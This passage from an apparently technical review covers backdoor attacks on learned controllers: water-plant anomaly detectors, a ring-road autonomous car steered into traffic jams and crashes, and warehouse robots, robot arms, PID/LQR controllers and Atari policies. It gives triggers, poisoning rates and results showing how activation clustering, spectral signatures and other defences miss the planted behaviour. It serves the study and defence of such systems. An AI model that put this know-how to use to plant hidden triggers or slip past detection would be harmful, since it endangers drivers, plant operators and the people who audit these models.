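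That fall is at least as large as the one Walita and colleagues achieved with a backdoor, although the datasets differ. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Detection in Differential Relays* (2025) reports success rates above 99.7% for a similar attack on some of the networks that detect false data sent to relays. As a defence, it proposes training the detector on altered examples as well. So even if a plant removed every backdoor from its detector, an attacker with access to the sensor data could still mislead the detector.

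A backdoor reduces the work during an attack, because the attacker doesn't have to calculate new false readings at each moment. This advantage may be small. By Walita and colleagues' published timings, their backdoor saves computing time over the faster of the earlier methods only after about 57,000 altered rows.

Erba and colleagues also found that replaying old, normal-looking data increased the number of alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. The detector reacted to the mismatch between the replayed readings and the genuine ones. A reconstruction-based detector without a backdoor is therefore difficult to deceive by simple means. A backdoor can remove that protection for any row that contains the trigger.

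### Physical checks that would still notice the fault

Fixed rules and mechanical switches don't learn from data, so a poisoned training set can't change them. They don't show whether a model has a backdoor, but they can detect a fault that a backdoored model misses. They help most if they use a different sensor and a different connection from the model, because an attacker who falsifies a shared reading can defeat both.

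The simplest check is a limit on one reading. The control system in Jean and Kuniyilh's grid is meant to keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value. If a fault raises the voltage to 1.10, a relay that compares it with the upper limit will detect this without machine learning. Their method keeps the trigger's changes to the data small, so it would have trouble making 1.10 look like 1.05, though it might hide a voltage only just above the limit. The model is more useful for locating faults, where a single limit can't replace it.

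In the water network, the most effective trigger changed only the reported states of pumps and valves. Tank-level readings could remain genuine, in which case an ordinary high-level alarm would still sound before an overflow. Some BATADAL attacks also falsify sensor readings. A plant would need something like a float switch wired directly to a siren or the pump's power supply to guard against those.

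A water balance can reveal faults before any reading reaches its limit. For a tank with straight sides, the change in level over a period Δt is

Δh = (Q_in − Q_out) · Δt / A

where Q_in and Q_out are the flows in and out and *A* is the tank's floor area. With an area of 100 square metres, an inflow of 80 cubic metres per hour and an outflow of 30, the level should rise by half a metre in an hour. If it falls instead, water is escaping or at least one reading is wrong. Small leaks can still go unnoticed. If the inflow meter is accurate to 2%, it can be off by 1.6 cubic metres per hour, so a leak of one cubic metre per hour disappears in the measurement error.

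The trigger was also easy to recognise. Twelve on/off devices have 4,096 possible combinations, and Walita and colleagues found that 4,008 of them never occurred in the normal data. A program could store a list of the other 88 and flag any combination that isn't on it. The list has to come from trusted records or the plant's control rules, because the poisoned training set also contains the trigger. Rare but legitimate combinations, such as those during repairs, would cause some false alarms.

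In this scenario, the attacker alters the data on its way from the central control system to the detector. If the control system's log is intact, comparing it with what the detector received would expose the false pump states. This comparison requires no knowledge of the network's neurons and works for any trigger that exists only in the detector's copy of the data.

If the attacker has also falsified the log, the operator needs evidence from the equipment. *Time Constant* (2024) proposes identifying pumps, valves and similar devices by their transient response, or how they and the process behave just after a change. A real pump takes time to reach full speed, and pressure and flow rise with it. A false report that a pump has started would not produce this pattern in independent measurements.

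Similar checks are possible on power lines. *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* (Saber, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) considers attackers who falsify the far-end measurement so that a differential relay misses a fault. The first part of the paper's detector calculates a mismatch index from an electrical model of the protected line. If the reported currents are inconsistent with how the line behaves, the relay should not rely on them, even if they appear to balance.

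A skilled attacker may know the model of the grid and produce false readings that fit it. Operators can respond by changing the grid. In a common approximation, the power flowing along a line is

P = (δ_1 − δ_2) / x

where δ_1 and δ_2 are the voltage angles at its ends and *x* is its reactance, which limits the flow. With an angle difference of 0.1 and a reactance of 0.5, the flow is 0.2 in the units that engineers use for such calculations. If the operator lowers the reactance to 0.4 and the angles stay the same, the true flow becomes 0.25. An attacker who doesn't know about the change and still reports 0.2 gives the deception away.

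Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, combine physical adjustments to power lines with a group of neural networks whose outputs are combined to classify the data. They designed the method to counter false readings tailored to fool a detector without a backdoor, so they did not test backdoor removal. The networks need retraining after the grid changes, and the backdoor may return if the operator reuses poisoned data. Adjusting the lines doesn't have this weakness, but it requires suitable equipment.

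## A car controller that causes traffic jams and crashes

A backdoored controller can cause damage directly, whereas an attacker who silences an alarm still needs a separate fault to cause damage. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a neural network that drives a simulated car, then tested whether two methods based on neuron activations could find it. They knew of no earlier backdoor attack on a traffic controller trained by reinforcement learning.

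### One automated car on a ring road

Dense traffic can develop stop-and-go waves without any accident or bottleneck. The study cites a real experiment in which drivers, evenly spaced on a circular track, tried to keep the same constant speed. Small deviations soon grew into waves of braking and accelerating. Drivers react to a slowing car after a short delay and brake harder to compensate, so the disturbance grows as it passes back from car to car.

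A single automated car can smooth out these waves if it drives the right way. Wang and colleagues simulated this in SUMO, an established traffic simulator, with 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring road 230 metres long. A standard model of human driving controlled every vehicle except the automated car, which was controlled by a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The network received the positions and speeds of its own car and the one in front, and output an acceleration.

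The controller learned by reinforcement learning. At each step it received the reward

r = [v* − √(average of (v* − v_i)²)] / v* + [c − √(average of (Δv_i)²)] / c

where v_i is the speed of vehicle *i*, v* the desired speed, Δv_i the change in speed since the last step, and *c* the largest possible change. A negative bracket counts as zero. If the desired speed is 5 metres per second and every vehicle drives at a steady 4, the first part is 0.8 and the second is 1. Both parts shrink when some vehicles stop while others speed up.

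In the test, the clean controller took over after 100 seconds, when waves had already formed. About 50 seconds later, all the vehicles were moving at a nearly uniform 3.8 metres per second, with gaps of about 5 metres.

The in-distribution trigger in this study is a combination of the automated car's speed, the speed of the car in front, and the distance between them. Cars on this road often drive at 4 metres per second, and often slow to 2 metres per second in a traffic wave. But an automated car is rarely still driving at 4 metres per second when it is just over 2 metres behind a car driving at 2 metres per second, because a sound controller would normally have braked earlier.

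Another driver can create the trigger without touching the automated car or its sensors. The driver in front directly controls one of the three numbers and can change the gap by slowing down. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, later examined how reliably this works on the same kind of ring road. They calculated the traffic states from which the car in front could bring both cars into the trigger condition, then tested 1,000 of those states chosen at random. The attempt succeeded in over 99% of them. This shows that an attacker need not wait for the trigger to occur by chance, although the success rate does not apply to all traffic because the test excluded states from which the calculation predicted failure.

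Wang and colleagues planted the backdoor by retraining the clean controller on 80,000 ordinary samples and 800 trigger samples, a poisoning rate of about 1%. In their scenario, the attacker then gives the model to the user.

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller performed about as well as the clean one. Over 400 seconds of driving, it earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean controller. This 0.2% difference could easily be chance, because each average comes from only three runs with different starting times.

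### A jam, then a crash

One version of the attack brings back stop-and-go traffic waves. At 155 seconds, the car in front slowed to 3.64 metres per second, while the automated car was 13.45 metres behind it and travelling at 3.99 metres per second. The clean controller accelerates gently here, at 0.18 metres per second squared, and traffic keeps flowing. The backdoored controller braked at 2.1 metres per second squared. Five seconds later, in a second trigger state, it accelerated at 0.59. By about 180 seconds, the waves had returned and some vehicles had stopped completely. Such waves travel away from where they start, which makes them hard to trace to one car.

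In the other version, the automated car crashes into the one in front. Wang and colleagues call this an insurance attack because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault in such a collision, so the attacker could claim damages.

At 308 seconds, the automated car was doing 3.99 metres per second, 2.17 metres behind the attacker's car, which was doing 2.23. In these conditions, the clean controller brakes at 2.98 metres per second squared, while the backdoored one accelerates at 0.78. The table shows the next second under each controller, calculated from these values assuming that both accelerations and the speed of the attacker's car stay constant.

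| Time | Clean controller: speed | Clean controller: gap | Backdoored controller: speed | Backdoored controller: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 308.0 s | 3.99 m/s | 2.17 m | 3.99 m/s | 2.17 m |
| 308.5 s | 2.50 m/s | 1.66 m | 4.38 m/s | 1.19 m |
| 309.0 s | 1.01 m/s | 1.90 m | 4.77 m/s | 0.02 m |

In the simulation, the backdoored car hit the one in front at 309 seconds. Both cars stopped, and soon every car on the ring had stopped. With the clean controller in the same situation, there was no collision.

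The failure to brake did far more harm than the acceleration. At an unchanged speed, the automated car would still have covered the gap in 1.2 seconds, rather than one. This was even clearer on a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles in each lane, where the backdoored car accelerated at only 0.09 metres per second squared and crashed a second later. A filter that checks the size of commands would not have flagged either command. A separate emergency brake that compares the gap with the closing speed could have overruled the network, but the simulated car didn't have one.

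The team repeated the single-lane crash attack with 20 random starting conditions, and it succeeded every time. This result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 86%, but the difference hardly matters for a backdoor that causes collisions. The backdoor also worked in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, which engineers use to stop a network from memorising odd details of its training data. The team tried only one strength of penalty, so a stronger one might have had more effect.

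### Activation clustering

Wang and colleagues considered most existing defences unsuitable because they rely on features of images. They chose two that work on activations and so can, in principle, handle any kind of input.

The first, activation clustering, searches training data for poisoned samples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues developed it for classifiers in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). Suppose an attacker has added stop signs with a sticker to the training data and labelled them "speed limit". The trained network gives these signs the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it does so because it recognises the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Its activations should therefore differ between the two kinds of sign.

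The defender trains the network on the suspect data, runs every training sample through it, and records the activations in the last hidden layer. For each label, a program then reduces each sample's activations to about ten numbers and splits the samples with that label into two groups using k-means. This procedure starts with two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

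K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to work out whether the split separates poisoned samples from clean ones. Chen and colleagues proposed three checks. The quickest is to compare the groups' sizes. Their clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, whereas a class with 15% poisoned samples usually split 85 to 15. A slower check is to retrain the network without one of the groups, then use it to label that group. The group is probably genuine if most of its samples get their existing label, and probably poisoned if most get some other label.

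The remaining check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. For each sample, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where *a* is the average distance to the other samples in its own group and *b* is the average distance to the samples in the other group. The score for the whole set is the average over all samples. It is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they run into each other.

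For example, if four samples have a single activation each, with values 0, 1, 10 and 11, k-means puts the first two in one group and the last two in the other. For the first sample, *a* is 1 and *b* is 10.5, so its score is about 0.90, which is also the average of all four. If the activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead, the same split has an average score of 0.47. Those samples are evenly spaced and don't form two meaningful groups, so a middling score is not evidence of a backdoor. Detection depends on how much higher the score is than for clean data of the same kind.

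Activation clustering was extremely accurate in its first tests. On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, it correctly sorted 99.97% of samples into poisoned and genuine, while clustering the raw images achieved only 58.6%. It made no mistakes on US traffic signs or film reviews. When the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class, it still sorted about 99.9% correctly. Unlike most other defences, it needs no trusted data.

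Even then, the silhouette score was less convincing. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and most poisoned ones scored 0.13 or more, so Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. But the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poisoned samples. Chen and colleagues concluded that retraining without the suspect group was the best of the three checks.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to the last hidden layer of the ring-road controller. Neither the clusters nor the silhouette score revealed the backdoor. K-means did not separate the 800 trigger samples from the 80,000 genuine ones, and the silhouette score was almost the same for the poisoned data (0.75) as for the genuine data (0.74).

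Both scores are far above the threshold for images, so a defender who used that threshold would have flagged clean data as containing a backdoor. A score of 0.74 suggests that ordinary driving already falls into two distinct groups. Wang and colleagues don't identify the groups, but obvious guesses are braking and accelerating, or traffic with and without waves.

A defender can learn almost nothing from the difference of 0.01, because trigger samples make up only 1% of the data and can hardly move an average. Even if they all had a perfect score of 1 and the other scores stayed the same, the average would rise only from 0.740 to 0.743. The score can expose a backdoor only if k-means puts the trigger samples in their own cluster, and here it apparently split the data along a larger division instead.

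### Spectral signatures

The second method treats poisoned samples as outliers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume, like Chen and colleagues, that a trigger strong enough to change a label also strongly affects the activations in the late layers. They look for the direction in which these activations vary most. If a minority of samples lies far from the rest, it adds variation along the line between the two groups, so the main direction of variation points towards the minority.

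For each label, the defender calculates the average activations R̄ and subtracts them from those of every sample. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the main direction *v*. The outlier score of sample *i* is then

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x_i) is the list of the sample's activations. This is the squared distance from the average, measured along the main direction only. The defender removes the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned at most, and trains a new network on the rest.

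For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and ten samples share a label. The first neuron's activation varies between 0.9 and 1.1 across the samples. The second neuron's activation is 1 for the nine clean samples and 5 for the poisoned one. Nearly all the variation is in the second neuron, so *v* points along it. The second neuron's average activation is 1.4, so the clean samples score (1 − 1.4)² = 0.16 and the poisoned one scores (5 − 1.4)² = 12.96.

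Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with 250 or 500 poisoned images in each test. In most cases the method removed all but a few of them. In the worst result of their main tests, it missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained only on clean data made the same mistake on 1.2% of the triggered pictures. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of "pets", but it failed when they applied it to the pictures instead of the activations.

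They also proved when separation is possible. Let μ_c and μ_p be the average activations of clean and poisoned samples, ε the poisoned share, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The outlier scores can separate the groups reliably if

|μ_c − μ_p|² ≥ 6σ² / ε

This guarantee requires the averages to be about 8σ apart when 10% of the samples are poisoned, and about 25σ apart when 1% are, which is roughly the share in the car's training data. The method may still work at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant. The condition still shows that the task is harder when there are fewer poisoned samples, the clean samples vary more, or the averages are closer together.

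The controller has no labels, so Wang and colleagues split the samples into accelerations and decelerations and ran the method on each set. In every case they examined, the trigger samples' scores fell within the range of the genuine ones. A defender who removed the highest-scoring samples would mainly have discarded genuine driving data.

Both methods have failed on images too. Guo and colleagues note in their survey that activation clustering separates the samples poorly if the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on networks trained in the ordinary way. The silhouette scores of clean and triggered sets overlapped so much that many sets of only clean pictures looked more suspicious than sets containing triggered ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019),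 the researchers gave spectral signatures an advantage by revealing which class they had poisoned. The class had 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones, and the method could flag 135, but in most tests it found none of the poisoned ones. So the failure on the ring road is not unique to controllers, though it is probably more likely with them. Work on spectral signatures continues, for example in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies models trained on program code.

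### Why the trigger samples blended in

Chen and colleagues' explanation for the method's good results on images also suggests why it failed here. A traffic-sign classifier has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, so it produces clearly different activations for them. A stop sign with a sticker keeps much of the stop-sign pattern and stands out among the speed-limit signs. A car controller has no such classes. It turns every combination of speeds and gap into a number, and the right number usually changes gradually from one combination to the next.

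When the trigger appears, the backdoored controller accelerates, while the clean one brakes hard in the same traffic state. The command depends entirely on the last hidden layer, so that layer's activations for the trigger must differ from those for nearby states in which the backdoored car still brakes. But they need not differ from the activations for thousands of ordinary states in which it accelerates by a similar amount. Both detection methods compare a sample with large parts of the data at once. A method that compared it only with similar traffic states might do better, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

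A simple check of the sensor values would not have caught the triggers either. The team measured how far the trigger samples lay from the centre of the genuine data, using a distance that accounts for how speeds and gaps normally vary together. The typical triggers for the jam and the crash were both closer to the centre than the most unusual 1% of genuine samples.

The detection test also favored the defender, because both methods need samples with the trigger, which a customer who receives only the finished model would probably not have. In the study, the methods had all 800 trigger samples and still missed them.

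One failed test is enough to show that these methods can't be relied on for controllers, but it doesn't show how often they fail. The detection results come from one network design in one simulator, at speeds of about 14 kilometres per hour and with only a few numbers as input. A network that processes camera images or readings from many sensors might represent a trigger differently. The team analysed only one layer, and it chose triggers that resemble normal traffic, so a less careful attacker might have been easier to catch. Other ways of using activations may work better. Monitoring them while the agent runs has succeeded on a different agent in a simulated maze-like world.

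Wang and colleagues also did not test fine-pruning, which they ruled out because it had reduced accuracy on images. The usual pruning procedure would need changes for this controller. Its neurons use the hyperbolic tangent as their activation function, which gives outputs between −1 and 1, so a very active neuron can have an average activation near zero if its positive and negative values cancel out. Ranking the neurons by their average absolute activation would avoid this problem. However, a neuron that stays near −1 or 1 on ordinary inputs would still not count as dormant, even though it contributes only a constant.

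### Later tests on cars and traffic lights

Researchers have since planted backdoors in other driving agents, with similar success. *Don't Watch Me* (2022) used patterns of surrounding traffic over time as triggers. The attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time, changed normal performance by less than 3.1%, and withstood the defences the researchers tried.

Defences have rarely been tested, and the most informative test concerns training data. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with crossroads and roundabouts, in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. The trigger was the movement of other cars, for instance two that overtook the automated car on both sides at once. The automated car then turned sharply left or braked suddenly. The attacker is assumed to work for a company that labels driving data, a service that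 many developers buy, and can alter 10% of the training data but not the training itself.

The team tested two defences, trajectory smoothing and DP-SGD. Trajectory smoothing evens out the recorded movements before training, which should blur the trigger. DP-SGD limits how much any single sample can change the network's weights and adds random noise to each change. The table shows how often the car failed to reach its destination when the trigger was present.

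| Map and planted action | No defence | Smoothing | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Easy, sudden braking | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Medium, left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium, sudden braking | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Hard, left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard, sudden braking | 100% | 31% | 100% |

Smoothing worked quite well against sudden braking, but the car still drove worse than a clean agent, with much lower rewards. On the two harder maps, even a clean agent failed in about a fifth of its runs, so most of the remaining failures there may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Smoothing did nothing to prevent the left turn, perhaps because that action involves steering as well as speed. DP-SGD prevented no failures at all. The researchers suspect that the poisoned samples don't change the weights unusually enough for DP-SGD's limits to matter.

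They did not test pruning, activation clustering or spectral signatures. They argue that most existing defences expect a fixed pattern and can't be applied directly to moving cars. This is a weak reason to leave out activation clustering, which needs only the activations for each sample. Wang and colleagues had already applied it to moving traffic.

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes a backdoor test on a real, pre-release commercial vehicle, with a visible object as the trigger. The system recognised the trigger in 8 of 10 attempts and missed the others because of the distance and the viewing angle. A trigger made of speeds and gaps depends on accurate measurements rather than a camera's view of one object.

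Traffic lights controlled by a trained network can have the same weakness. Such a controller is normally meant to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles at a junction. In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023), driving in a special way triggered the backdoor, and the controller then took only the attacker's waiting time into account. The backdoor had a negligible effect on normal operation. Everyone else at the junction has to wait, though this is less harmful than a collision.

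Most research on attacking traffic lights deals with methods other than backdoors. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) sorts earlier work into altered observations, interference with the learning process, and false-data attacks that require many coordinated vehicles or access to the vehicles' communication channel, with no separate category for backdoors. As with plant alarms, an attacker who can send false reports, in this case about waiting cars, may not need a backdoor.

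Li and colleagues suggest a defence that doesn't target individual neurons: training the car's controller to stay out of any traffic state from which a malicious driver could reach the trigger. This would work even if the backdoor remained in the network, but they left it for future work, and the defender would have to know the trigger to calculate which states to avoid. An owner who doesn't know the trigger could instead keep the car out of every state from which a collision might follow within a second or two. This would mean longer gaps between cars and perhaps somewhat less smooth traffic.

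## Robots with backdoored controllers, in simulation and on hardware

Younesi and colleagues designed a backdoor that is separate from the controller, whereas the backdoor in the ring-road car was part of the network that drove it. Their design leaves the controller's trained weights unchanged and uses a second, smaller network to change the controller's commands before they reach the wheels.

### A second network that multiplies the wheel speeds

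The simulated robot monitors stock in a shop and regularly returns to a charging station. It has two driven wheels and turns by running one faster than the other. The controller is a neural network that receives the robot's position and heading and the position of its destination, and outputs a speed for each wheel. The added network receives the same five numbers and outputs one number, *m*, which multiplies both wheel speeds.

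For wheels of radius *r* that are a distance *L* apart and rotate at speeds ω_l and ω_r, the forward speed *v* and the turning rate *w* are

v = (r / 2) · (ω_r + ω_l)

w = (r / L) · (ω_r − ω_l)

Multiplying both wheel speeds by *m* therefore multiplies *v* and *w* by *m*. Suppose the wheels have a radius of 5 centimetres and are 25 centimetres apart, and the controller commands 3 radians per second on the left and 5 on the right.

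| *m* | Left wheel | Right wheel | Forward speed | Turning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 rad/s | 5 rad/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.4 rad/s |
| 0 | 0 rad/s | 0 rad/s | 0 m/s | 0 rad/s |
| 3 | 9 rad/s | 15 rad/s | 0.6 m/s | 1.2 rad/s |

The added network has no effect at *m* = 1, stops the robot at *m* = 0, and makes it drive three times as fast at *m* = 3. The turning rate also triples at *m* = 3, so the robot at first follows the same curve as it would at *m* = 1.

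Younesi and colleagues trained two versions of the added network. In both, *m* should be 1 everywhere except in a 20 by 20 centimetre square around the charging station. In the first version, *m* drops to 0 inside the square. The simulated robot drove its normal route, entered the square and stopped about 9 centimetres short of the station, so it could not recharge. In the second version, *m* rises to 10 inside the square, and the wheel speeds jumped at the end of the route.

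The second attack is probably less dangerous than it sounds when the robot is 10 centimetres from its destination. The robot's network imitates a conventional controller that slows down as it approaches, setting its forward speed per second to 0.2 times the remaining distance. At 10 centimetres, the normal speed is 2 centimetres per second, so a tenfold increase brings it to only 20. The researchers report no collision. The same multiplier would be more dangerous halfway down a long aisle, where the robot's normal speed is higher.

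The added network was also somewhat active outside the square, where *m* deviated from its normal value by an average of 1.1% of its range in the first version and 3.4% in the second. The range in the second version is 9, so *m* was off by about 0.3 on average when it should have been 1. Much of this deviation may come from moments when the robot was just outside the square and *m* had already begun to rise.

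The choice of trigger is a bigger weakness. Younesi and colleagues want a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit, but the robot visits the charging station routinely, so any test that includes a charging trip would set off the backdoor. They argue that people would mistake the freeze for an ordinary malfunction. That may be true the first time, but if the robot freezes at the same spot on every trip, an engineer will soon investigate.

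They tested no detector or repair, so we can only infer from the design how well the defences would work. The backdoor is in an added network, so pruning or fine-tuning the main network would leave it in place, and a monitor that recorded only the main network's activations would not detect it.

Comparing the delivered model with its specification could reveal the extra network. The main network is a single chain of four layers with about 100,100 weights and biases. The attack adds a separate branch with about 4,600 more, and a multiplication at the end. An engineer who can open the file can check this quickly. The comparison fails if the model is sealed inside a device, or if a malicious supplier lists the extra network in the specification under a harmless name.

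Pruning might still work if the defender includes the neurons of the second branch. Those that respond only near the charging station are dormant everywhere else, and removing them would probably keep *m* close to 1. But the defender's recordings must exclude charging trips, because these neurons would be active during them and look useful.

An operator who still has the conventional controller could also run it alongside the network and compare their wheel speeds. The two never agree exactly, and over the test route the network's accumulated distance from its targets was 5.5% larger than the conventional controller's. But a multiplier of 0 or 10 would stand out while the robot was moving.

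### A printed trigger on a real floor

In *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research. Its policy uses a camera image and 36 laser distance measurements to steer the robot around obstacles to a goal. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. The planted actions were turning left, turning right, stopping, and driving straight towards an obstacle.

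In a simulation, an attacker can paste the same pixels into every image. The size, shape and colours of a real patch appear to change with the robot's distance, the viewing angle and the lighting, and dirt or another object may cover part of it. The attacker also controls only part of the policy's input. A patch on the floor doesn't affect the laser measurements, which depend on the surrounding walls and obstacles, so a patch that works in one place may fail in another.

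The team's full attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on the real robot, and when the patch was absent, the robot completed 89.1% of its runs. The attack succeeded only 43.4% of the time with a single fixed pattern as the trigger, and 56.7% when the team left simulated changes in lighting and viewing conditions out of the training. Against a policy trained with a different reinforcement-learning method, the full attack succeeded 76.3% of the time.

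All these figures come from the physical robot. The team trained the policies in a simulator but reports no attack success rate for simulation, so the study doesn't show how moving to hardware affected that rate.

The poisoning rate was 5%. At 15%, attack success rose to 89.4%, but the robot completed only 81.6% of its normal runs. An attacker who wants a more reliable trigger therefore risks a performance loss that the owner could notice.

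An earlier version of the paper gave the robot's safety software as the main reason simulated attacks weaken on hardware. This software limits speed, smooths commands and brakes before obstacles, whatever the policy outputs. Both explanations are plausible, and both may apply. Of the two causes, an operator can change only the safety software, but it didn't stop this attack. Huang and colleagues tested no defence designed for backdoors.

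The training simulator can be the source of a backdoor. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who publishes a simulator that other developers use. The attacker changes how the simulator carries out some actions but never sees or alters the rewards. In a test with TurtleBots, the robot normally avoided another robot at a crossing, but it accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. The team describes its tests as the first in which a reinforcement-learning backdoor carried over from a simulator to real robots.

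A developer could therefore check the reward function and find nothing wrong. But this attack needs a trigger that never occurs in normal operation, so a check for unfamiliar sensor readings might catch it. The speeds and gaps on the ring road, by contrast, looked ordinary.

### Robot arms that drop their parts

Zhang and colleagues compared two defences on real hardware. Their FANUC and xArm robots sorted screws by colour and packed items onto a tray. The attackers had altered 5 demonstrations, or 10% of the training data. When a common workshop object lay at the edge of the camera's view, the arm dropped a part while lifting it. The attack worked in 36 of 40 runs across both arms and both tasks. Without the object, the arms completed the task in 37 of 40 runs. A conventional safety filter would probably not stop the arm from dropping a screw, because doing so breaks no limit on position,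 speed or force.

The team tested the defences on the sorting task, with five triggered runs for each setting. The attack still worked in 4 of 5 runs at each of the two lower amounts of fine-tuning and in 3 of 5 at the highest, and the arm never completed the task.

The other defence cleans the camera image before the policy receives it. A program separates the objects that matter for the task from the background. It then finds suspicious background areas using the policy's attention, which shows the parts of the image that most influence its decision, and replaces those pixels. With this defence, the attack worked in 1 of 5 runs and the arm completed the task in all 5. One run therefore counted as both a successful attack and a completed task, which the study doesn't explain.

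Five runs are very few, but the difference in completed tasks is hard to attribute to chance. If image cleaning and fine-tuning worked equally well, image cleaning would succeed in all five runs and fine-tuning in none only about once in 250 such comparisons. The attack counts, 1 of 5 against 3 or 4 of 5, are much weaker evidence.

Image cleaning needs no retraining, but it takes time. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for use in machines, the arm completed 29 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 32 without it. Zhang and colleagues call the slowdown negligible, but 9% fewer parts might matter to a factory. However, a desktop graphics card showed no slowdown, and each figure comes from a single ten-minute run. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence assumes a trigger in the background and does not cover spoken or written triggers. They did not test pruning, which they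 consider impractical for robots in continuous use because it interrupts operation.

*When Attention Betrays* (2026) proposes another defence for robots that work from camera images. The defence reconstructs the pieces that the model divides each image into, to break the link between the trigger and the unsafe action.

### Controllers with no neurons to prune

Replacing a neural network with a conventional controller does not rule out a backdoor. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, in *BADControl*, planted backdoors in two classical types. One was the PID controller, which engineers use throughout industry. It calculates its command from the current error *e*, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error:

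command = K_p · e + K_i · (sum of past errors) + K_d · (change in e)

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller is defined by three numbers, K_p, K_i and K_d. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies several measurements by fixed numbers and adds the results. Engineers often calculate these numbers from recorded data, and an attacker who alters the recordings can make the controller overreact to a specific trigger, such as the car ahead speeding up and slowing down in a particular rhythm.

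The team tried this with two small robot cars driving at 1 metre per second. When the leading car varied its speed by up to 0.25 metres per second, the backdoored car crashed in half of the trials. With variations of 0.5 and 0.75 metres per second, it crashed in every trial. A car with a controller without a backdoor never crashed.

An ordinary search with Acero, a program that looks for dangerous driving manoeuvres in simulation, ran for 15 hours on each type of controller. In 30 runs per type, it found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR. At every step, Acero picks the action that brings a collision closest, but this trigger first requires the gap to widen for a while.

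Neither pruning nor activation monitoring can be applied to a controller that consists of three numbers, so the team tested defences that act while engineers choose those numbers. The simpler defence penalises large values. The table shows how strongly each poisoned controller amplifies a disturbance at its worst frequency, converted from decibels. The last column gives the best result from a range of penalties.

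| Task and controller | No defence | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance, PID | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Keeping distance, LQR | 5.2 times | 5.2 times |
| Staying in lane, PID | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Staying in lane, LQR | 1.9 times | 1.0 times |

The penalty had no effect in the worst case. In LQR tuning, it applies to intermediate values instead of the final numbers, so the calculation can still produce a controller with a strong peak.

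For LQR controllers, Burbano and colleagues therefore developed a second defence, which keeps the worst amplification below a chosen limit for every possible version of the clean recordings. They proved that the limit holds if the attacker changed no value by more than an amount the designer sets in advance. The designer has to guess this amount, and the guarantee does not apply if the guess is too low. In their simulations, the defence stopped the attacker from causing crashes.

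Simple controllers also give the defender an advantage. An engineer with a good model of the vehicle can calculate the amplification at every frequency, which is standard practice in control design. An unexpected peak would be suspicious even to someone who had never heard of this attack.

### Editing a finished policy

An attacker who can write to a stored model can also change the policy's own weights. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) did this without any training or test data in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, though they tested it on six Atari video games rather than robots. The edited agents took the attacker's chosen action more than 99% of the time in every game when the trigger was in the picture, and kept between 85% and 100% of their normal performance when it was absent.

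The team tested two defences, SHINE and BIRD, on three of the games. Both try to identify the trigger and then retrain the policy. Both defences worked against an older attack that poisons training, but failed against the edited weights. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, agents with the older backdoor averaged 20.9 after SHINE and 20.0 after BIRD, while agents with edited weights averaged −20.4 and −19.9.

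Vyas and colleagues did not test pruning, but one of their proofs suggests that it might work. On clean inputs, the edited policy performs exactly as well as it would without the backdoor neurons, which are inactive until the trigger appears. Pruning relies on this inactivity. The neurons also form a chain from one layer to the next, so removing any one of them should disable the backdoor, though the defender would still have to prune far enough to reach one. The researchers recommend analysing neuron activations, which they consider more promising than looking for triggers in the input, but they did not test that either.

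Researchers also built a backdoor into a software component that developers use for training. The component inserts the backdoor into every policy trained with it, so retraining a suspect policy is a safe remedy only if the training software is trustworthy too.

### A robot triggered by its own past moves

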